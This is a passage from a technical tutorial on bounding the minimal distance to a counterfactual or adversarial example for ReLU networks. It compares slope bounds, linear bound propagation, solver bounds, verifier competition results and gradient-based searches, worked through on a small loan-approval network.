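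The lower bound is poor because the network is much less steep near the applicant. Within 0.5 of x0, the second unit is off and the slope is only 0.5. Weng and colleagues use a local version of the bound for such cases. If L is the steepest slope within radius R of x0, the minimal distance is at least the smaller of |f(x0)| / L and R. With R = 0.5, that is the smaller of 2 and 0.5, so the bound rises to 0.5. Using both slopes gives a still better bound. Along any straight line from the applicant, the output rises by at most 0.25 over the first 0.5 of distance. The remaining 0.75 takes at least another 0.75 / 3.041 ≈ 0.247, so the distance is at least 0.747.

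Constraints sometimes make the slope bound exact. If savings cannot change, only the slope with respect to income matters. This slope is at most 0.5, so the distance is at least 2, and (2, 0) is a certified optimum without a solver.

For a larger network, L is hard to find. An overestimate of L still gives a valid but smaller lower bound. The simplest overestimate multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input. This assumes that every layer stretches the change by its maximum at once, which becomes less realistic as layers are added. On a three-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per layer, Weng and colleagues used this product to get an average L-infinity lower bound of 0.00007, while the closest adversarial examples they found were at 0.148, more than 2,000 times as far.

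Better overestimates exist, but no fast method can guarantee a close one. Froese and colleagues show that computing L exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two. Two papers from 2026 prove that exact computation is still hard for the much simpler class of networks with one hidden layer and only positive output weights, which includes the loan network. For these networks, L is the length of the longest vector that can be made by choosing a subset of the units and summing their weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. The loan network has four subsets, whose sums have L2 lengths of 0, 0.5, 3 and 3.041, but a network with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ subsets.

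*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether L reaches a given value under L2 is NP-complete for this class, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) extends the W[1]-hardness to every Lp norm with a rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. Approximating L to a fixed accuracy is easier when there are few inputs, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that the computation required must grow steeply as the accuracy tightens. Under L1 distance, however, L is the largest single coefficient, and Froese and colleagues compute it in polynomial time for this class.

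### Lower bounds from propagated lines

Even the exact L measures only how steep the network is at its steepest point. Linear bound propagation instead bounds the output over a chosen neighbourhood of the applicant. Fast-Lin, an algorithm by Weng and colleagues, does this by replacing each unit with straight-line bounds.

Suppose we want to show that no counterfactual lies within radius r. Over that ball, each unit's z stays between some bounds l and u. Fast-Lin replaces a unit that cannot switch by 0 or z, as a MIP does. If the unit can switch, its output lies between two parallel lines:

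u·z / (u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line, which also appeared in the MIP's relaxation, joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is u/(u − l), and it never falls below the graph because the ReLU is convex. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Since the slope is between 0 and 1, this line stays below z when z is positive and below 0 when z is negative.

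For an upper bound on the network's output, Fast-Lin substitutes the upper line for a unit whose output has a positive coefficient and the lower line for one with a negative coefficient. Repeating this from the last layer back to the inputs leaves a single linear function, w·x + b, that is at least f(x) everywhere in the ball. Its largest value there is

w·x0 + b + r‖w‖*

If the upper bound on the network's score within distance r is negative, a refused applicant has no counterfactual within r. The same calculation gives the bounds l and u for each layer in turn, starting with the first, and no step needs an optimisation solver.

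In the loan example, take r = 0.75 under L2. The first unit is always on. The second unit's z lies between −1.25 and 0.25, so the slope of its lines is 0.25 / 1.5 = 1/6 and its output is at most (x2 + 0.75)/6. Substituting this gives

f(x) ≤ 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 − 0.625

The right-hand side is at most −0.625 + 0.75 × 0.707 ≈ −0.095 in the ball, so the distance is at least 0.75. At r = 0.8 the same calculation gives +0.052, although no counterfactual is that close, so a positive result is inconclusive. Fast-Lin uses binary search to find the largest radius it can prove, which here is √46 − 6 ≈ 0.782. The counterfactual at (0, 1) gives an upper bound of 1, so the distance is between 0.782 and 1, and the ratio of the bounds is 1.28.

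The brackets are wider for real networks. In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with exact L-infinity distances from Reluplex on small digit classifiers with 20 units per layer. They measured the distance to a randomly chosen wrong digit and averaged it over 100 images.

| Layers | Fast-Lin's lower bound | Exact distance | Closest example found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
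| 3 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

The exact distances were 2.5 and 3.0 times Fast-Lin's lower bounds, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. With 1,024 units per layer, exact distances were infeasible to compute. The attack's distance was 4.2 times Fast-Lin's bound for two layers and 6.7 times for three, so the bracket was wider for the deeper network.

Weng and colleagues' other algorithm, Fast-Lip, bounds the local slope by working out the worst case for each input separately. Its bounds were usually weaker than Fast-Lin's, but on the two-layer networks it gave the better L1 bound (4.86 against 3.93 with 20 units per layer). The largest of several valid lower bounds is also valid, so it makes sense to run both and keep the larger result. CLEVER, an earlier method, estimates the slope from random samples. Its averages were closer to the exact distances than Fast-Lin's,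 but sampling can miss the steepest place, so a CLEVER score is not a proven lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

### The bound from an unfinished solver run

A MIP solver that minimises the distance also has a lower bound whenever it stops. Each open branch has a relaxation, and no counterfactual in that branch can be closer than the relaxation's minimum. As Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, the solver's overall lower bound is the smallest of these minima. A single difficult branch can therefore keep this bound low. If three open branches have minima of 0.81, 0.79 and 0.45, the solver has proved only that the distance is at least 0.45.

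In the loan example, the solver's bound before its first split was 0.277, worse than the slope bound of 0.329, which takes one division to compute. A tighter starting box raised the solver's bound to 0.640, still below Fast-Lin's 0.782. Quick bounds like these are therefore worth computing even after a solver has run for an hour.

Solver logs usually give a percentage gap instead of a ratio. Gurobi and CPLEX measure the gap as a fraction of the upper bound, so a gap of 35 per cent means the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54. If the objective was the squared L2 distance, the ratio between the bounds on the distance itself is the square root of that, about 1.24.

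### What current verifiers can decide

The leading verifiers combine propagated lines with branch and bound. When the lines are too loose to give a conclusive answer, the verifier splits a unit into its on and off cases and propagates again in each. At r = 0.8 in the loan example, Fast-Lin's bound of +0.052 was inconclusive. With the second unit off, the output is at most 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.6. With it on, the output is at most 0.8 × 3.041 − 2.5 ≈ −0.067. Both bounds are negative, so one split proves that the distance exceeds 0.8.

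The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound, includes the conditions from each split when it propagates bounds, and runs on GPUs. It also adds cutting planes (extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation), and for smaller networks it can pass its bounds on the units to a MIP solver.

It won the latest annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eleven teams took part, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second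 with 3,108. Results varied considerably between networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time per query | Decided by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 7 layers of 250 units | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |
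| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 89% |

Reluplex took from seconds to days on queries about the collision-avoidance networks, and sometimes did not finish. α,β-CROWN now settles many of those queries in about two seconds. Four verifiers also decided all 100 queries about networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so random formulas of this size are evidently manageable, even if the worst case is hard.

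The percentages for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate how well verifiers do on ordinary queries, because the organisers of those benchmarks removed the queries that simple propagation could prove. A larger test without this filter ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5 per cent of the queries overall, and between 1.3 and 14.3 per cent depending on the network. The competition used a deliberately difficult sample of 60 of these queries, and α,β-CROWN decided 63 per cent of them.

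A lower bound is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from α,β-CROWN. The competition does not yet require verifiers to give a checkable proof when they report that no counterfactual exists, though the organisers name this as a longer-term goal. For now, the cross-checks suggested for MIP results also work for verifiers.

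Rounding can also make the two bounds contradict each other. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove that none existed while another got credit for finding one. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the example no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. When bracketing the distance, it is better to accept a counterfactual only if it changes the deployed network's decision.

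### From a fixed radius to a distance

These success rates are all for questions about one fixed radius. Finding a distance takes a series of such questions, as in the bisection described earlier.

When the aim is a small ratio of upper to lower bound, the best radius to try next is the geometric mean of the two. For the bracket from 0.329 to 2, that is √(0.329 × 2) ≈ 0.811, and either answer reduces the ratio from 6.1 to at most its square root, 2.5. The verifier finds no counterfactual within 0.811, so the next radius is √(0.811 × 2) ≈ 1.274. This time it finds one, say (0, 1), and the upper bound becomes that point's distance, 1, rather than the query radius. After these two queries, the ratio is 1.23.

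Bisection converges on the radii that are hardest to decide. Bosman and colleagues note that running times tend to become prohibitive near the decision boundary. Just below the minimal distance, a proof that the ball contains no counterfactual has almost no slack, and just above it, only a tiny part of the ball contains counterfactuals. A verifier that decides 95 per cent of queries at a fixed radius may therefore fail to determine the distance for many more than 5 per cent of inputs.

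A timeout moves neither bound. If the query at 0.811 had timed out, the bracket would still be 0.329 to 2, but the verifier might finish at a smaller or larger radius. A "no" at 0.516 and the same "yes" at 1.274 would leave a bracket of 0.516 to 1. Queries at radii closer to 0.811 may also time out, and the remaining interval is then the result. Recording a timeout as a "no" would produce an unproved lower bound.

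Searches that use propagation alone need similar care. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) repeats its test 15 times, until the range of radii is at most 2⁻¹⁵ wide, or about 0.00003. But the upper end of that range is a radius at which the proof failed, and there may be no counterfactual near it. In the loan example, such a search with Fast-Lin would converge to 0.782, which is 5 per cent below the true distance. The paper therefore reports only a lower bound.

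A verifier can reuse much of the work from one query in the next. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of on and off units that a verifier has ruled out. In the loan example, no counterfactual within radius 1 has the second unit off, so none within a smaller radius does either, and the verifier can skip that case. It can't do the same for a larger radius, because a combination that is impossible within 0.5 may be possible within 0.8. Their method made verification up to 1.9 times faster on three kinds of task, one of which was finding this radius. Bosman and colleagues instead reuse a MIP solver's search tree and bounds, which let them settle some queries that had timed out when solved from scratch. They used the open-source solver SYMPHONY and do not claim that their baseline is competitive with the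 best verifiers.

Many verification queries concern boxes, which correspond to L-infinity distance, but their results also bracket the L2 distance. The L2 length of a change is never less than its largest component, so in the loan example the minimal L-infinity distance of 0.714 is a lower bound on the minimal L2 distance. The counterfactual that attains it, (0.714, 0.714), has an L2 distance of 1.010, which is an upper bound. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is at most √2 with two features, but it can reach about 55 with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

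### Narrowing and reporting the bracket

Further computing should go to the weaker bound, but the bracket alone is not enough to tell which one that is. Restarting the fast search from several points can help identify it. If the upper bound keeps falling, it was weak. If many restarts find nothing closer, the slack is more likely to be in the lower bound, though a search can miss the same counterfactual every time. In Weng and colleagues' small networks, the attack's distances were only 4 and 19 per cent too large, while the lower bounds were too small by factors of 2.5 and 3, so more time on the attack would hardly have narrowed the brackets. Querying a verifier at a radius between the two bounds does not require knowing which is weaker, because any answer improves one of them.

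A useful report for the loan applicant would give "L2 distance between 0.782 and 1, ratio 1.28", together with the constraints, the margin, the time limit and the method used to compute each bound. The bounds give no reason to prefer the midpoint, 0.891, over other values in the interval, so it should not be reported as the distance.

Averages over many inputs should include those on which the solver did not finish. Suppose 90 inputs have an exact distance of 0.10 and the other 10 have brackets from 0.15 to 0.45. Averaging the lower and upper bounds separately puts the mean distance between 0.105 and 0.135. Dropping the 10 unfinished inputs would give 0.100, which is below that range.

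## Fast approximate searches and how they miss the closest point

The upper bound in a bracket usually comes from a heuristic search, which finds a counterfactual quickly but does not prove that none is closer. Most heuristic searches for neural networks follow the gradient. Their update rules differ, but in the two-unit loan network all the gradient searches below end at or near (2, 0) if they start from the applicant. That point is at L2 distance 2 from the applicant, while the closest counterfactual is at 0.822.

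### Penalty methods

Penalty methods drop the requirement that the decision must change and charge a price for not changing it. The sum of loss and distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed is one example, written here with the weight λ on the loss:

λ(f(x) − y)² + d(x, x0)

where y is the desired output. They minimise this by gradient descent, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y.

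Suppose y is 0 and d is the squared L2 distance. At x0 the second unit is off, so the search changes only income and settles at x1 = 2λ / (λ + 4). This gives x1 = 1 for λ = 4 and x1 = 1.98 for λ = 396. The output there is −4 / (λ + 4), which is negative for every λ, so raising λ moves the point closer to approval but never reaches it. Setting y slightly past the threshold, at 0.1, makes the point valid once λ reaches 40.

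Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven penalties. The one they found most effective becomes, for two classes,

d(x, x0) + c × max(0, −f(x))

This penalty falls to zero at the threshold, and its slope does not shrink on the way, so a finite c is enough to reach the threshold. They use a binary search to find the smallest c that produces a valid point. In the loan example, again with squared distance, descent from x0 stops at x1 = c/4 when c is below 8, and at (2, 0) once c reaches 8.

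For any c above about 0.71, the objective is lowest at the true closest counterfactual, (0.135, 0.811). Descent from x0 misses this point because neither the distance nor the penalty has any slope in the savings direction, so savings never changes.

These methods have to keep each feature within its allowed range. Clipping features after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective leaves no slope beyond the limit, so the search can get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner's third option writes each feature as (tanh(w) + 1) / 2 and searches over w, which keeps the feature between 0 and 1 without clipping.

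### Repeated linear projection

DeepFool, the fast search by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point and jumps to where that linear function is zero:

x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

DeepFool repeats this step until the decision changes. With several classes, it computes the step to each other class and takes the shortest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy and say it may not reach the optimum.

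In the loan example, the first step lands on (2, 0). The output there is exactly 0, so the search stops at a point 2.43 times as far away as the closest one.

That ratio has no upper limit. Replace the slope of 0.5 with s, and reset the constant so that f(x0) is still −1:

f(x1, x2) = s ReLU(x1 + 1) + 3 ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − (1 + s)

DeepFool now goes to (1/s, 0). The closest counterfactual is at distance 2.5 / √(9 + s²), which is always below 0.84. With s = 0.01, DeepFool's answer is at distance 100, about 120 times as far as the closest counterfactual. With s = 0, DeepFool has no direction to follow because the gradient at x0 is zero. Feature ranges limit the ratio, but they can prevent the search from finding any counterfactual. If s is 0.1 and income cannot exceed 5, a search that changes only income ends at (5, 0), where the output is −0.5, still short of the boundary.

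DeepFool has another weakness, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, set out to fix. Each step starts from the current point, and nothing pulls the search back towards x0. Their method, FAB, projects both points onto the hyperplane where the current linear function is zero, and mixes the results:

x ← (1 − α) P(x) + α P(x0)

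Here P is the projection, which also keeps each feature within its range. The weight α is the distance from x to the hyperplane divided by the sum of the distances from x and x0 to the hyperplane, capped at a value such as 0.1. FAB also overshoots slightly to cross the boundary. After each success, it moves a tenth of the way back towards x0 and continues.

Suppose a search has reached (0.9, 0.6), where both units are on. DeepFool moves to (0.914, 0.681), at distance 1.139, and stops. Without the overshoot, FAB moves next to (0.843, 0.693), at distance 1.091. Each further round of FAB removes about 18 per cent of the remaining gap to (0.135, 0.811), so ten more rounds bring the distance down to 0.828.

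But if FAB starts at x0, both projections are (2, 0) and it never changes savings either. Croce and Hein therefore add restarts from random points at half the distance from x0 to the best counterfactual found so far, which here is a circle of radius 1. The second unit is on along a third of this circle, and a run that starts there finds the closest counterfactual. The probability that ten restarts all miss it is under 2 per cent.

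Restarts are much less reliable with more features. If the application had 18 more features that the network did not use, the second unit would be on at only about 1 per cent of the starting points, and ten restarts would miss the closest point about 90 per cent of the time.

### Searches within a changing radius

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a counterfactual within a fixed radius of the input. It takes small steps that raise the output and, whenever a step goes beyond that radius, moves back to the nearest point within it. Pal and colleagues use PGD to find a distance by bisecting on the radius, with ten starting points for each radius.

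This resembles bisection with a verifier, except that a failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual lies within the radius. From x0 with a radius of 1, PGD climbs to (1, 0), where the output is −0.5. If all the starting points fail like this, the bisection moves to radii above 1 and never returns to the smaller radii that contain the answer.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoid the separate bisection by adjusting the radius at every step. Their method, FMN, sets the radius r as follows:

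- Before it has found any counterfactual, r is the current distance from x0 plus the linear estimate of the distance still to go, |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖*.
- If the current point is a counterfactual, r shrinks by a small percentage, and never exceeds the best distance so far.
- If the current point is not a counterfactual but an earlier one was, r grows by the same percentage.

After each adjustment, FMN takes one gradient step and projects the result into the ball. The percentage and the step size both shrink over the run, so the point crosses back and forth over the boundary in smaller and smaller steps and moves along it to a local optimum. But (2, 0) is a local optimum, since every nearby boundary point is further from the applicant.

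FMN can also start from a known counterfactual. It first runs a ten-step binary search between that point and x0 to get near the boundary. Starting from an approved applicant at (0.5, 1.2), the search reaches about (0.325, 0.779), at distance 0.844, and later steps can reduce the distance to 0.822. Starting from an approved applicant at (2.5, 0) would lead back to (2, 0), so it is worth trying several starting points.

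### Sampling and copying

Some searches need no gradients. Growing Spheres, which Pal and colleagues adapt as one of their baselines, draws random points in successive shells around x0 until some change the decision. It keeps the nearest of these and then undoes any unnecessary feature changes. In the loan example, about 12 per cent of the points between distances 0.8 and 1 are valid, so a thousand samples give a result very close to 0.822.

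With 18 more features that the network ignores, fewer than one in a million points in that shell would be valid, and the search would probably find nothing until a distance of about 1.3. Undoing the changes to the ignored features would then remove much of the excess distance, but this would not work if each of those features had some effect on the output.

NICE starts from the nearest person in the training data who received the desired decision and copies that person's values into the application, one feature at a time. If that person is at (0.5, 1.2), copying income alone gives (0.5, 0), which the bank still refuses, but copying savings alone gives (0, 1.2), which it approves. Raising savings is a good direction, but the distance of 1.2 is much larger than necessary.

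Artelt and colleagues note that evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter and recombine candidate inputs, are the most popular choice for categorical features. These methods usually return a feasible answer without guaranteeing that it is optimal.

### Four errors and how to test for them

The results above go wrong in different ways, and three of the four are cheap to detect.

| Error | Example | Test |
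|---|---|---|
| The decision has not changed | (1.98, 0) from a penalty method, with output −0.01 | Run the deployed network on the returned input |
| The point breaks a constraint | (2, 0) when income cannot exceed 1.5 | Check each constraint in C |
| The point lies beyond the boundary | (0, 1.2) from NICE | Bisect between the point and x0 |
| The point is in the wrong region | (2, 0) from DeepFool | Restarts, different methods and a lower bound |

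Image attacks applied to tabular data often return points that break the data's constraints. Pal and colleagues gave FAB only the feature ranges and DeepFool no constraints, and most of the points these methods returned changed the decision but broke a constraint. FMN more often returned nothing. Rounding a category to a permitted value after the search can undo the change of decision, so the decision has to be checked after any rounding.

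Wachter and colleagues avoided fractional values of race by running the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and keeping the closer result. This works well for one yes/no feature, but three features with five categories each would need 125 runs.

Pulling a point back to the boundary takes very few evaluations of the network. FAB's final search draws a straight line between the outputs at the two ends of the segment and tries the point where that line crosses zero. For NICE's answer, the output is 1.1 at (0, 1.2) and −1 at x0, so the first trial point is (0, 0.571), which the bank refuses. Repeating the calculation between this point and (0, 1.2) gives (0, 0.833), exactly on the boundary. (Croce and Hein's printed formula adds the two outputs in the denominator where it should subtract one from the other, so it needs correcting before use.)

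This search only checks points on the line from x0 to the returned point. Solving the small convex problem for that point's linear region removes this limit, and here it moves (0, 0.833) to the true closest point. Neither step changes (2, 0), because it is already the closest counterfactual in its region.

Detecting that a search has ended in the wrong region requires searching elsewhere. If two methods return valid points at different distances, the further one is not the closest counterfactual. If they agree, both may have missed the same closer point. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail together. In the loan example, Carlini and Wagner's penalty, DeepFool, FAB, PGD and FMN all lead from x0 to (2, 0), but their agreement is little evidence that (2, 0) is the closest counterfactual.

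It is more informative to combine a gradient method with one that starts from different information, such as NICE or a search of the regions that contain data. Even then, only a lower bound on the distance can show that the answer is nearly optimal. Fast-Lin's lower bound of 0.782 implies that the point at (2, 0) is at most 2.56 times as far away as the closest counterfactual, and that the point at distance 0.822 is at most 1.05 times as far.

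### DASH

DASH, by Pal and colleagues, combines several of these remedies. It keeps a list of up to 16 promising points that have not yet changed the decision and expands them for up to ten rounds. The network evaluates the new points in batches to save time. Each round uses three kinds of move.

**Single-feature moves.** DASH first multiplies the absolute values of the layers' weights to get a limit L_j on how steeply the output can change with feature j. By the slope bound, a successful change to feature j alone must be at least Δ / L_j, where Δ is the output's shortfall. DASH tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times this amount in both directions. It also tries both ends of the feature's permitted range and every permitted category. These moves don't depend on the gradient, so they can find a feature whose slope is currently zero.

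**Gradient moves.** From up to 16 of the best points, DASH follows the gradient for 0.125 to 32 times the distance that the local linear function predicts. It also tries moves that change only the few features with the largest slopes.

**Rays from the original input.** DASH uses the linear function at a point it has visited, but starts again at x0 and moves to where that function predicts the boundary. This addresses the drift in DeepFool, because the step from x0 to the new point does not include the detour that led to the visited one.

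In the loan example L is 0.5 for income and 3 for savings, so the basic moves are 2 and 0.333. Leaving aside DASH's small margin of 0.0001, the useful points in the first round are:

| Move | Point | Output | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1 × 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Savings, 2 × 0.333 | (0, 0.667) | −0.5 | 0.667 |
| Savings, 4 × 0.333 | (0, 1.333) | 1.5 | 1.333 |
| Gradient move from (0, 0.667) | (0.027, 0.829) | 0 | 0.829 |
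| Ray from x0, using the slopes at (0, 0.667) | (0.135, 0.811) | 0 | 0.822 |

The point (0, 0.667) is in the region where both units are on, although it is not a counterfactual. The gradient there shows how much savings affect the network's output, and a single ray from x0 then reaches the exact closest counterfactual.

DASH applies the constraints to every point before evaluating it and accepts a counterfactual only if the network's output passes the margin. At the end, it bisects up to 20 times between the best counterfactual and x0, keeping the categories fixed. This corrects results that lie too far beyond the boundary.

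DASH chooses which points to expand by giving each a score, where lower is better. The score is the point's distance from x0 plus an estimate of the remaining distance, which assumes that the output keeps improving at the same average rate. At (0, 0.667), the output has improved by 0.5 over a distance of 0.667 and needs to improve by another 0.5, so the estimated remaining distance is the same and the score is 1.333. A minimum separation between the chosen points is meant to keep them diverse, but at 0.00001 it does little more than remove duplicates.

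A weakness of the ranking is that a point just short of where a useful unit switches on shows no improvement, so it ranks last. The list still has room for such points when there are two features, but higher-ranked points may push them out when there are many.

Some counterfactuals are out of DASH's reach altogether. Take 12 features that each range from 0 to 1, an applicant with all of them at 0, and the network

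f(x) = ReLU(x1 + ... + x12 − 11) − 0.5

The unit is off unless the features add up to more than 11. While it is off, the gradient is zero, so DASH can only change one feature per round. Ten rounds can change at most ten features, so the sum never exceeds 10 and DASH returns nothing, although setting every feature to 1 would lead to approval. All the gradient methods above also fail from this starting point. NICE would succeed if the training data contained at least one approved applicant. Pal and colleagues say that an empty result from DASH does not show that no counterfactual exists.

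### A proved error bound near the boundary

None of these searches comes with a bound on its error. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proves one for a very simple search, provided the input is close enough to the boundary. The search computes the gradient once, at x0, and moves in a straight line along it until the output first reaches zero. The length of this line, t, is at least the minimal L2 distance, d, because the line ends on the boundary.

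The theorem makes three assumptions: f is smooth (it can be differentiated any number of times), the boundary fits inside some ball, and the gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Then for any angle α below 45 degrees there is a radius σ such that every input within σ of the boundary satisfies

d ≤ t ≤ 2 cos(α) × d

These inputs form a tube around the decision boundary. Inside the tube, the distance found by the search is at most 1.41 to 2 times the distance to the closest boundary point, depending on α.

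The proof controls two sources of error. Close to a smooth boundary, the gradient at x0 points almost straight at the nearest boundary point, and α limits how far off it can be. The boundary is also nearly flat at that scale, and lies between two parallel planes at distance cos(2α) × d on either side of the nearest point. In the worst case, the line has to reach the far plane at an angle α, which takes a length of

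d × (1 + cos(2α)) / cos(α) = 2 cos(α) × d

A larger α gives a better factor because it comes with a stricter requirement on flatness.

Brau and colleagues also derive a tube radius that is guaranteed to work. It is largest for a factor of about 1.461, where it equals roughly 0.135 times the smallest gradient near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative there. The tube is therefore very thin when the network's gradient changes quickly near the boundary.

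A ReLU network's slope jumps from one region to the next. Brau and colleagues suggest treating the network as an approximation of some smooth function. But for the loan network itself, the theorem fails in every tube around the boundary, however narrow. An applicant at (1.99, 0.4999) has an output of −0.005 and a gradient of (0.5, 0), so t is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. This is 5.7 times the true distance of 0.0017, because the second unit switches on just above the applicant. The same error occurs arbitrarily close to (2, 0.5), where the boundary has a corner. Rounding the corner over a width w restores the theorem, but the guaranteed radius is then at most about 0.02w.

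The theorem is consistent with the hardness results because it applies only to inputs inside the tube. In smoothed versions of the 3-SAT networks, the closest counterfactual is either nearby or at a very large distance M. If the applicant were always inside the tube, following one line would distinguish the two cases and solve 3-SAT quickly. So if P ≠ NP, some of these applicants must be outside the tube.

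If σ were known, it would be easy to check whether an input is within σ of the boundary, since t ≤ σ implies d ≤ σ. For an input that passes, t / 1.461 would be a proven lower bound on d, with almost no extra computation. But σ depends on the gradient and the second derivative all along the boundary, and Brau and colleagues say that it cannot be deduced explicitly for an arbitrary classifier.

They estimate it from test images instead, as the smallest distance at which t exceeded the chosen multiple of d. This estimate tends to be too large, because testing more images can only lower it. Their values of d also came from fast searches, and any that were too large would have caused violations to be missed. A few images in their experiments violated the bound within the estimated radius, so t / 1.461 is not a proven lower bound when σ is estimated.

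## How approximate distances compare with certified ones

If a fast search has no proved error bound, we have to measure its error by running it on networks small enough for an exact method and comparing the distances. Published results vary widely. On small image classifiers, the shortest distance found by a group of searches was on average 2 to 5 per cent above the minimum. On census data, the distances found by one well-known method averaged more than ten times the minimum. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the tests.

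### Ninety searches per network (2017)

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested Carlini and Wagner's penalty method on two versions of a handwritten-digit classifier with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights. One version had adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network. For each of 10 test images and each of the nine wrong digits, they searched for the nearest image that the network would label as that digit, which makes 90 searches for each combination of network and distance metric. The penalty method found a first candidate, and Reluplex then bisected between 0 and that candidate's distance until the remaining range was below 0.001.

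| Network | Distance used | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, certified | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The distances and improvements cover only the searches that Reluplex finished. Carlini and colleagues excluded the ordinary network's L1 results because only six of those searches had finished. They concluded from the remaining results that attacks of this kind are close to optimal.

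Some of the errors behind these averages were large. In many cases the certified distance was 30 or 40 per cent lower than the attack's, so the attack overestimated the distance by 43 to 67 per cent. The errors also clustered by image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the certified L-infinity distances were 21 to 47 per cent lower than the attack's. The 90 searches used only ten images, so one or two images with large errors can change the average considerably, and the results are weaker evidence than 90 independent searches would be.

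Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction and converging to an inferior local minimum. When they moved the starting point a small step towards the certified answer, gradient descent found that answer. Random steps did not help much, and in practice nobody knows the right direction beforehand.

The attack gave a very good estimate of the relative difference between the two networks. On the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean certified distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's distances rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack's percentage errors were similar on both networks, so they nearly cancelled in the ratio. They would not cancel if the training had made the network harder to search without moving its boundary.

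The paper also gives averages over all 90 searches, using the best distance found before the timeout when Reluplex did not finish. For the ordinary network under L-infinity, including the unfinished searches lowers the mean improvement from 11.6 to 6.0 per cent. The lower figure is not a better estimate of the attack's error, because Reluplex had less chance to find an improvement in a search it did not finish.

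### Seven attacks on 18 image classifiers (2023)

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test, using only the L-infinity distance. For both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), they trained three network designs in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with extra steps that make a network easier for a solver to handle. The resulting 18 networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. They dropped images on which the exact solver crashed, which left 2,241 from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR10.

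The experiment ran seven attacks on every image and kept the nearest valid answer. The attacks were DeepFool, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's method, the Brendel and Bethge attack (which moves along the decision boundary), two simpler gradient attacks and random noise. MIPVerify, the MIP software by Tjeng and colleagues, then computed the exact distance. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours including test runs, or roughly 1.1 core-hours per distance.

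The best of the seven answers was on average 4.09 per cent too far away on MNIST and 2.21 per cent on CIFAR10. A run that gave the attacks less computing time had errors of 4.65 and 2.04 per cent, and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. More computing time for the attacks therefore made little difference to the errors.

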